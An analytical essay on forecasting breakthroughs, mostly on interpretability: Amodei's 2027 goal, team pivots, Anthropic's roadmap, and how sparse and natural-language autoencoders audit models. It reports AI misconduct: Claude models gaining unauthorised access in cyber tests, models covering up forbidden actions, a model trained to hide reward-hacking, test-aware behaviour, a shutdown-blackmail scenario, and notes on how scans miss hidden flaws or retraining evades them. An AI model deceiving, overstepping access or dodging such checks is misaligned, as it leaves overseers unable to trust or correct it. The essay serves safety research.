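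A funder could use the clinical trials in the same way. Only 13% of them finished on time, and running a trial is much more familiar than growing a kidney, so 13% might be a rough upper limit on the chance that the kidney is ready on schedule. The limit doesn't hold if the laboratory head has allowed more spare time than the trial investigators did, and the funder can ask her whether she has.

When a project lacks even a loose comparison, *The uniqueness trap* (2025) advises breaking it into parts that do have precedents. The kidney would need a human trial and a regulator's approval, both of which have long track records. There is no such record for growing its blood vessels, and the whole project may well depend on that step.

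The analogy with IT projects fails for scientific breakthroughs. A scientist who forecasts one is usually saying that people will soon learn something they don't yet know, and we can't tell from a database of finished projects how long that takes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the Apollo moon landings to argue that even the most famous firsts had precedents, and they cite NASA's leaders, who insisted that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. That is a good reason to compare Apollo with earlier spaceflights, but it doesn't apply when the knowledge is still missing.

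The objection that people can choose whichever reference class gives the rate they want is harder to answer. Hajek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the reference class problem arises when we can classify the same event in several ways. The kidney forecast is a promise by a biologist, a plan for a medical product and a claim about something nobody has done before, and each description may have a different base rate. Hajek argues that every probability is conditional on some description, so these rates don't contradict each other. But Hajek concedes that we still have the problem of knowing which rate to rely on, and a funder has to choose one.

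The best a funder can do is probably to put several classes side by side. The cases earlier in this account supply four.

| Reference class | Share that succeeded | Main difference from the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Promising laboratory findings that became licensed treatments within about 20 years | 5% | Each was a single finding, not a whole field |
| Clinical trials that finished on time | 13% | The work was familiar |
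| Honours theses that students submitted by the date they predicted | 30% | The work was familiar and nearly done |
| Collins's forecasts for genomics in 2010 and 2020 that were met or mostly met | 42% | One person made them all, and some were easy |

All four classes consist of insiders' own promises or plans, so multiplying by a ratio for optimism would count it twice. The choice of class matters much more than the insider's statement. It moves the answer from 5% to 42%, while a hopeful forecast about a trial's result would raise a 20% probability only to 29%.

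A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If preparing for lab-grown kidneys is worthwhile at any chance above 3%, then preparing makes sense, because all four classes give a higher chance than that. A hospital that should cancel its new dialysis unit only if the chance is above 70% should keep the unit, because no class gives a chance that high. But if a decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 20%, the table doesn't help, and the funder has to argue about which class fits best.

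Data can sometimes settle which projects belong in the same class. Oxford Global Projects tested whether bridges and tunnels differed in their overruns, found no significant difference, and put them in one class. It had only 18 British railway projects, below its minimum of 20 for a class, so it recommends using international figures for them. Cantarelli and colleagues write that a narrower class fits the project better but contains too few cases to be reliable. They also cite researchers who argue that fusion power stations, which nobody has built, should be compared with other projects that were just as new and complex.

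Somebody still has to choose which classes go in the table. An enthusiast could add DNA sequencing and the Covid-19 vaccines, which both beat expectations, but those are single successes, and a proper class would also include failures such as the pig-heart programmes of the 1990s. It would help if a sceptic and an enthusiast each named their classes, and explained why they fit, before either looked up the results. Even then, every class might lack the kind of surprise that decides whether the kidney works. Critics of the method argue that in construction, too, past overruns measure known risks but not new kinds of problem.

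### When an insider deserves more weight

The ratios from the trial survey average over hundreds of investigators, most of whom had given listeners no special reason to believe them. Some insiders can forecast better than this average.

The best reason to give a researcher's forecast weight is a scored record of her past ones. Suppose the kidney researcher has made 20 dated forecasts about her laboratory's experiments. She called success likely for eight of the ten experiments that worked and two of the ten that failed. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which would raise a base rate of 20% to 50%. A cautious listener would use a somewhat smaller ratio, because 20 forecasts is a small sample and skill at predicting next year's experiments may not carry over to predicting where a whole field will be in 2034.

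An insider may also have data that nobody else has seen. If a piece of tissue in her laboratory has filtered blood for a month, the listener should judge that result directly. Suppose 60% of programmes that succeed by 2034 would produce such a result, and 10% of those that don't. The ratio is then 6, which raises a probability of 20% to 60%. Her confidence adds little beyond this, because the result is presumably what made her confident. Benjamin and colleagues advise committees that review trials to press for evidence, such as feasibility studies, when investigators make very confident claims. If she can't show the data to anyone, a listener can't tell whether her confidence is based on private knowledge or just hope.

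A forecast also deserves more weight when its horizon is short, because less can go wrong and more of the work is already visible. Oxford Global Projects says that the record of past projects is more reliable early in a project, while estimates based on the project's own details become more informative in its later stages. The outside reviewers of the laser fusion campaign were right about the next seven months but too hopeful about the next few years. Even a near-term outcome can be unpredictable, though, as it was for the trial investigators.

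Finally, an insider's forecast deserves more weight when it goes against her own interest. The trial survey gives a rough idea of how much. About 59% of investigators thought a positive result more likely than not, and 56% of those investigators' trials had one. That leaves about 11 positive results among the other 43 trials, or 26%, for a likelihood ratio of 0.45. (Benjamin and colleagues also give the share of optimistic investigators as 72%, which would make the ratio even lower.) An investigator's reluctance to predict success would therefore lower a 20% base rate to about 10%, which in odds is a bigger change than her optimism would have justified.

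Benjamin and colleagues also found that investigators who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing forecast better than those who gave moderate answers, while the most confident did worse. This is partly because most trials ran late, so anyone who expected delays would have scored well.

A gloomy forecast can serve the speaker's interest. A professor who says that a lab-grown kidney is fifty years away may be protecting her reputation, and a researcher who works on pig kidneys gains if funders lose faith in lab-grown ones. A gloomy forecast deserves more weight when the head of the kidney laboratory writes in her grant application that she doesn't expect to succeed by 2034, because saying so could lose her the grant.

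## What has been forecast for interpretability

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, stated a goal for interpretability for 2027 and made a separate bet on a date between 2030 and 2035. The two claims are easy to confuse. Since then, two of the best-known teams in the field have changed what they work on, and Amodei has begun forecasting how much risk slower AI development would remove. Almost none of these claims includes a probability.

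### The 2027 goal and the five-to-ten-year bet

Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Speaking for himself, Amodei wrote that he could see a realistic path to a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", and that on the field's current trajectory he "would bet strongly in favor" of getting there within 5 to 10 years. His essay also includes a conditional forecast and a warning.

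| Claim | Kind | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Goal | The start or the end of 2027 |
| A reliable way to diagnose very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years | Forecast without a number | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| A lead of one or two years over China could decide whether the diagnostic works in time | Conditional forecast | Only if the United States gets such a lead and uses it this way |
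| AI may advance too fast for even the 5-to-10-year timetable | Warning | When very powerful AI arrives |

Taken literally, "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, which gave Anthropic about 20 months from the essay's publication. Many people would use the phrase to mean before 2027 ends, which gives about 32 months. In early December 2026, the deadline is either four weeks or almost 13 months away, depending on the reading.

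The word "most" is just as vague. If interpretability methods reliably find six of a model's ten known faults, they detect most of them, even if the four they miss include a tendency to deceive the model's developers. Nobody can count undiscovered faults either, so the share detected may look high only because the total leaves them out.

"Bet strongly" could mean a probability anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and Amodei named no stake. He also didn't make clear whether he was confident about five years or only about ten. Someone who gives the diagnostic an 80% chance by 2035 might give it only 50% by 2030.

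The earliest date in the bet is more than two years after the latest date the goal could refer to. The goal may have been easier, since detecting that a model has a problem takes less than diagnosing it, and the bet covers even very advanced AI. Another possibility is that Amodei would not have bet on the goal.

His forecast was an inside view, based mostly on the field's short run of fast progress. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, internal patterns that match concepts people recognise, in one medium-sized model. It had also traced a small number of circuits, the groups of features that carry out steps of the model's reasoning. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could have done either. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more features, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them, and the company expected a model to have millions of circuits.

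MacKenzie thought a technology's committed users were the most certain about it. Amodei may be closer to them than to the researchers, because he runs the company and does not do the experiments. However, Chris Olah, who pioneered the field, and several other researchers commented on his drafts.

In the essay, Amodei called for more researchers to work on interpretability and mentioned that Anthropic was hiring. He said the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in it too. He also argued for limits on selling AI chips to China, which he had long supported for other reasons, because they might give interpretability more time. All these appeals are most persuasive if success looks close but not certain. An extra year or two would hardly matter if the diagnostic were 20 years away, and nobody would need to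 help if it were sure to arrive in 2026.

He opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, at least for the time being, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". As the head of an AI company, he had an obvious reason to oppose such a law. But his admission still shows that, less than two years before the earliest date his deadline could mean, he did not think anyone could write down the test that interpretability was supposed to pass.

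### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer models completely, which means working out how every part of a model contributes to what it does. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team had stopped pursuing this goal. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". The team would instead work directly on safety problems and use tasks with measurable results to check its progress.

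One of their reasons was that one of their own forecasts had failed. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler pieces that people can label. They predicted that a detector built from these pieces would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They had also improved the method's technical scores without learning much about whether it could do what they wanted. A funder who saw only those scores would probably have thought the work was on schedule.

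Anthropic may still meet its goal. A tool might detect most problems without anyone understanding the whole model, and Nanda and colleagues could not rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and money. But their experience is a reason to doubt that finding more features and circuits, the kind of progress Amodei cited, will be enough.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, writes that Nanda thinks interpretability's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda is one of the field's founding figures, so these doubts go against his own earlier hopes. But his team has just switched to a new approach, which gives it some reason to play down the old one.

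One reader of the announcement, who had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems years earlier, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another objected to choosing research because it should produce useful results within ten years, arguing that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. If the second reader is right, even sincere near-term forecasts can do harm by steering people away from the discoveries needed to meet the forecast dates.

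Other insiders remain hopeful about fully understanding models. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, calls reports of that goal's death "greatly exaggerated" and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how models work. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful still. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the examples that convinced them that models jumble unrelated concepts together, including one he had helped find. In his early audit of one language model, only about 2% to 4% of the units he examined were not yet understood.

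Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says only that the outlook "may be far better" than he had feared. If he is right, what the field spent years trying to untangle was never badly tangled, so its past progress is a poor guide to how fast it will move. But researchers could know what each unit in a model responds to and still not know whether the model would deceive someone.

Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* comes closer to naming a date. It says researchers can build the tools they need before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, meaning models far more capable than people. The date of that deployment is also uncertain. If it comes in 2028, the forecast is that researchers can build the tools within about two years, but if it comes in 2050, the forecast is much weaker. Goodfire's business also depends on people believing that interpretability will work.

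Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully. Over the previous year, he wrote, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

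Lindsey attributes the change mostly to what safety work now needs. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning out. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These are good reasons to do more urgent work, even for someone who still expects full understanding eventually.

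Lindsey neither repeats nor withdraws the 2027 goal in the opening account of the change. The estimate of six to 18 months from the update means June 2027 to June 2028, which overlaps with the later reading of the deadline. But that estimate is for when the research will be useful, and a tool can be useful long before it reliably detects most problems. An outsider therefore can't infer much from the change of focus about whether Anthropic still expects to meet the goal.

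It does complicate Amodei's bet, which was conditional on the field's "current trajectory". If he meant the pace of progress, the condition may still hold. If he meant the work of mapping features and circuits, two major teams have since moved some or all of their effort to other work. If the diagnostic doesn't exist by 2035, his defenders could then argue, as the fusion planners' defenders did, that nobody had tested the forecast.

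### Anthropic's record on dated goals

Anthropic has been much more precise about some of its other safety goals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, and began publishing dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the company described the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and accepted that falling short would "reflect poorly". Anthropic wrote in the roadmap that it hoped and expected to meet its targets on time or early, which makes them forecasts as well as goals. However, it gave no probabilities, and it judges for itself whether it has met them.

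Anthropic (2026) reported the first two goals complete on April 2. It had launched some ambitious security projects and written an internal report on how long to keep data. Five more goals had been resolved by October 19.

| Goal | Due | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | Broadly achieved, but without matching physical security |
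| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 2026 | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Achieved |
| Automated red-teaming that outperforms people | January 1, 2027 | Achieved early |
| Checks that models follow Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. It wanted an automated method of red-teaming, or attacking its own system to find weaknesses, that would outdo the hundreds of people in the bounty. It compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of the filters meant to block such questions. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks or months.

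Anthropic reported this success more than ten weeks before the deadline. One would expect this kind of success from AI's recent record, because people can check whether an attack got past a filter.

The goal due on October 1 did involve interpretability. In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic planned to assess systematically whether its Claude models follow its constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. The assessments would include findings from interpretability research, and Anthropic would test its assessment methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its intentions. It also planned to check its training data systematically.

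Anthropic reported that, by October, all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also published tests that used misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had stopped running the data checks routinely because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

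A strict judge would call this a miss because Anthropic did less than it had planned, while a lenient one would say it had done most of the work. Anthropic met the interpretability part under either reading, but that part was easy to meet because it required Anthropic to use interpretability findings in its assessments, not to show how often those findings were right.

Anthropic says it has achieved or broadly achieved six of the seven goals, or 86%. This would be a poor base rate for the 2027 interpretability goal, because most of the seven were things that a company can finish by assigning enough people to them, such as a report or a prototype. The leaders of the Human Genome Project forecast the end of sequencing well for much the same reason. Anthropic also extended the deadline for one goal by four and a half months, and the only goal it retired was the one closest to interpretability.

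Neither the May list nor the October list includes the 2027 interpretability goal, although both include other targets for 2027. The roadmap is meant for "tangible practices", so Anthropic may have left the goal out because it depends on a research result. In the roadmap, Anthropic commits to reporting whether it meets the listed targets, but it makes no such commitment for the interpretability goal.

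### How much time alignment needs

Interpretability is one part of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and Amodei's more recent forecasts are about alignment as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies should slow down. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

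The forecast has two conditions, and "greatly" could mean cutting the risk by half or by nine-tenths. It also resembles his 2025 claim that a lead of one or two years could decide whether interpretability was ready in time. Seventeen months later, he still put the useful amount of extra time at a year or two. The two claims describe different outcomes, so he had not simply postponed a date, but it would be reasonable to ask him how much of the original need those 17 months had met.

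In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that people could make AI's risks "very small" with the right choices. He wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group does not think people are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

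The reply and Amodei's September forecast could both be right. If the risk of a catastrophe were 20% and two extra years of work would cut it to 5%, Amodei would be right that the risk had fallen greatly, and Lifland would be right that it was not very small. They disagree mostly about the November claim, though Lifland concedes that Amodei does not explicitly say the risk can become very small without international coordination.

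They also differ over how to gain the time. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Even five months is less than half of the shortest delay in Amodei's September forecast. If governments adopt nothing stronger, the forecast's condition may never be met, in which case nobody will learn whether he was right about what an extra year could do.

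Each side's forecast supports the policy it prefers. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and the case for a pause is stronger if alignment will take a long time. Anthropic wants to keep building AI at a slower pace, which looks safer if alignment can be solved soon.

In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, he also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

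One of several approaches may work even if each will probably fail, as with the ten laboratories trying to grow a kidney, so that last judgement is less gloomy than it sounds. Patel says Christiano hopes that AIs will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

If Christiano is right about superintelligence, Amodei could win his bet and still see interpretability arrive too late. Suppose the chance of superintelligence stayed at a third every year, which Christiano did not claim. The chance of reaching the spring of 2030, about three and a half years away, without it would be

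$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{3.5} \approx 0.24$$

A diagnostic that arrived at the early end of Amodei's range would be in time in only about one case in four. Amodei had raised the same worry in 2025, writing that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

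## What verifying safety would require, and what the tools do now

An interpretability tool could be ready in time and still not do what people need. Explaining one odd answer is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has noticed, and finding some flaws is much easier than showing that a model has none. Each of these three tasks needs its own test.

| Level | A test that would show it | State in December 2026 |
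|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known behaviour | Change the supposed cause inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted | Done for single cases, often incompletely |
| Finding a flaw planted by testers | Give auditors a model with a secret flaw and count how often they find it | Done, but unreliably when auditors can't see the training data |
| Finding most natural flaws | Record what the tool flags, then compare it with flaws that people discover in other ways | Some found, but no reliable estimate of the share |
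| Showing that a dangerous tendency is absent | Show that the tool would almost certainly have found the tendency, even in a model that hides it | Not done |

Verifying that a model is safe would require showing that it has no flaws. Anthropic's 2027 goal is to detect most model problems, and the closest match for that is finding most natural flaws, meaning those that arise in training without anyone intending them.

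### Explaining a known behaviour

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict what comes next. The information the model uses to choose its words must be somewhere in these numbers, but people can't read them directly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

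$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present (never below zero). In the standard version, researchers train the network to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The sum penalises using many features at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one text. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two penalties. People, or another AI model, then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes". The dictionary may have no feature for what an auditor is looking for.

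Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used similar features to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they mean harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the fall to a feature linked to refusing requests, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down that one feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

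This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. But they called the work preliminary, and unlike an auditor looking for an unknown flaw, they knew which behaviour to explain and could trigger it whenever they liked.

SAEs have done worse on practical tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using them to detect users with harmful intentions. A linear probe, a simple detector that researchers train directly on activations from labelled examples, did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. This was the failed prediction that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later gave as one reason for the team's change of direction. SAEs could still be useful, because a probe can only find what somebody already knows to look for. But splitting a model into millions of labelled features hasn't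 automatically produced a better safety tool.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that needs no fixed dictionary, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the reasoning that a description must contain real information if the other copy can recover the activation from it.

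The researchers score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

A score of 0 means the rebuilt activation is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The copies first train on summaries that another Claude model wrote, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 20% to 40% of the variation is lost, and nobody knows whether it ever includes anything dangerous.

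The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details were common and that further training did not make them rarer. For example, a description of a line from a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby points in the text. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and an auditor cares about claims about what the model was thinking.

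Even so, NLAs helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the NLAs' descriptions long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had decided that the user was not really an English speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not.

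In another test, the auditors asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method based on SAE features supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That difference matters for safety, and the answer alone would not have revealed it.

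NLAs also let researchers test cause and effect directly. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the NLA's description to be about a mouse, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to adjust the model. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of its lines were odd.

These are selected cases, so they show that NLAs can produce a useful lead but not how often they do. NLAs would also be hard to use on everything a model does, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it describes. Its makers consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. The Jacobian lens is an alternative that needs less computation. It reads concepts from a model's middle layers with one simple calculation per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey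 (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a new version of the lens picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Finding a planted flaw

Auditors can't learn their success rate from an ordinary model, because nobody knows all its flaws. So in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a known flaw. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

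Four teams of people tried to discover the model's hidden objective. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data. The result was encouraging for auditing, but it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. In later tests where AI agents did the auditing, an SAE helped when its training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may have been mostly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Such documents may not exist for a flaw that arises naturally.

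Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on generic text. An AI agent had to find the reason for the model's odd habits. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

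NLAs therefore made success at least four times as likely, but the agents still failed in about six attempts out of seven. An auditor can try again, of course. If each attempt has a 13% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no known answer to check them against. The benchmark also contains one flawed model and no sound ones, so it can't measure how often the agents would report a flaw in a sound model.

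The test may also have been easier than a real audit because someone auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual biases but never the idea behind them.

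### Finding natural flaws

Anthropic found its most serious recent incidents by searching records of what its models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

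Anthropic had by then audited and released Opus 4.6 without knowing about the incident. This shows that researchers searching for natural flaws can miss something serious because they look in the wrong place. It isn't strong evidence against NLAs, since they can only find problems in the transcripts they are run on, and the faulty test setup was partly to blame.

The best evidence that NLAs can find something natural and hidden concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well only during the test. To measure this awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and checked whether the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses to a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected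 anything. The figure was 26% on a standard set of software problems and under 1% in ordinary use. A similar analysis of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found unstated suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's published safety assessment.

Nobody can check these percentages against the model's actual beliefs, but the measure changed in the expected direction when the researchers made test questions more realistic or adjusted the model's internal representation of being tested.

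One test gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers could check the NLA against the model's written responses, and the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the researchers sampled only 50 from each, which mostly missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion. If a suspicion shows up in 0.5% of tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about a 22% chance of including one. But sampling can't be the whole problem, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

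To estimate what share of natural flaws a tool finds, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch fish twice and see how many turn up both times. Suppose an interpretability team finds 12 flaws in a model, a team that tests only its behaviour finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. If the two teams worked independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

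so the interpretability team found about 60% of them. This would be a fair test of whether a tool finds most flaws, but it has a serious weakness. A flaw that the model hides from both teams is like a fish that never enters a net, and the estimate leaves it out. The flaws most likely to be missing are also the ones that matter most.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Auditors can show other people a flaw they have found, but if they find none, they have to argue that their method would have caught one. That argument depends on how often the method catches flaws that exist.

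Suppose people give a new model a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency. A scan has a specificity of 95%, which means that it correctly clears 95% of safe models. If $s$ is the share of dangerous models that the scan catches, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (1 - s)}{0.1 \times (1 - s) + 0.9 \times 0.95}$$

| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
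|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |

The last row uses the top success rate from the NLA benchmark only as an illustration, because finding the motive behind a set of habits is a different task from flagging a dangerous model. If a scan did catch only 15% of dangerous models, a clean result would be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

False alarms affect the reliability of a clean result much less than missed detections do. If a scan caught 90% of dangerous models but cleared only 80% of safe ones, instead of 95%, a model it cleared would still have just a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Someone who wants to show that a model is safe should therefore spend most of their effort on raising the share of dangerous models the scan catches.

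To be 95% confident that a scan catches at least 90% of dangerous models, testers would need it to catch all 29 dangerous models in a test of 29. For 99%, they would need it to catch 299 out of 299. The models would also have to be dangerous in different ways, since testing 299 models with the same planted flaw would show only that the scan can find that flaw.

Tests on planted flaws may not reveal a scan's true catch rate. Suppose a scan catches 90% of planted flaws but only 50% of natural ones. Its makers would report a remaining risk of 1.2% when the true figure was 5.5%, nearly five times as high, and their tests would not reveal the error. Such a gap could easily arise. The model in the auditing game had read documents that named and explained its motive, which gave it a clear concept for an NLA to put into words, whereas a tendency that grew out of ordinary training might be spread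 over many habits with no concept connecting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a model may be unable to put some of what its activations contain into words. For example, it may be unable to state the trigger for a planted hidden behaviour, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

The error could also go the other way, because Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its motive, while many natural flaws aren't hidden. Nobody can yet tell which of these differences matters more for the flaws people worry about most.

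A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if developers retrain a model each time it fails. Suppose a scan catches half of dangerous models, and developers retrain and rescan each model that fails. If the retraining doesn't remove the danger, and the second result is independent of the first, 75% of dangerous models will pass within two attempts. The risk after a pass is then 7.7% instead of 5.5%. It could be higher still, because the retraining might teach the model to avoid whatever the scan detects.

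### Nanda's argument and the reply

People who think interpretability is essential usually argue that a deceptive AI could say whatever its developers want to hear but would struggle to fake its internal computations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once agreed, but in May 2025 he argued that people who reason this way hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. He thought both had serious flaws, and he didn't expect current lines of research to make either highly reliable for superintelligent AI, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

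Nanda gave several reasons for doubting that the tools can verify a model's safety. They miss things and reconstruct activations imperfectly. Researchers have no known correct account of what is happening inside a model to check their findings against, so they can't be sure how much they understand. Models seem to contain some tidy structure along with many partly learned heuristics and special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the tidy part, but he couldn't be certain. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to check, and even 99% might not be enough. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

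NLAs appeared a year later and address only some of this. They are good at raising possibilities nobody had thought of, as with the answers in Russian, a use Nanda had hoped for. But they still lose a fifth or more of the variation in activations, and there is still no independent record of what a model believes to check them against. The test that gave the 12% to 15% figures also used a small, older model that was not designed to resist the tool.

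Nanda's forecast deserves some extra weight because it went against the interests of his own field and because he could name the obstacles, most of which remain. But it doesn't cover a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, because he didn't feel able to predict what they might discover.

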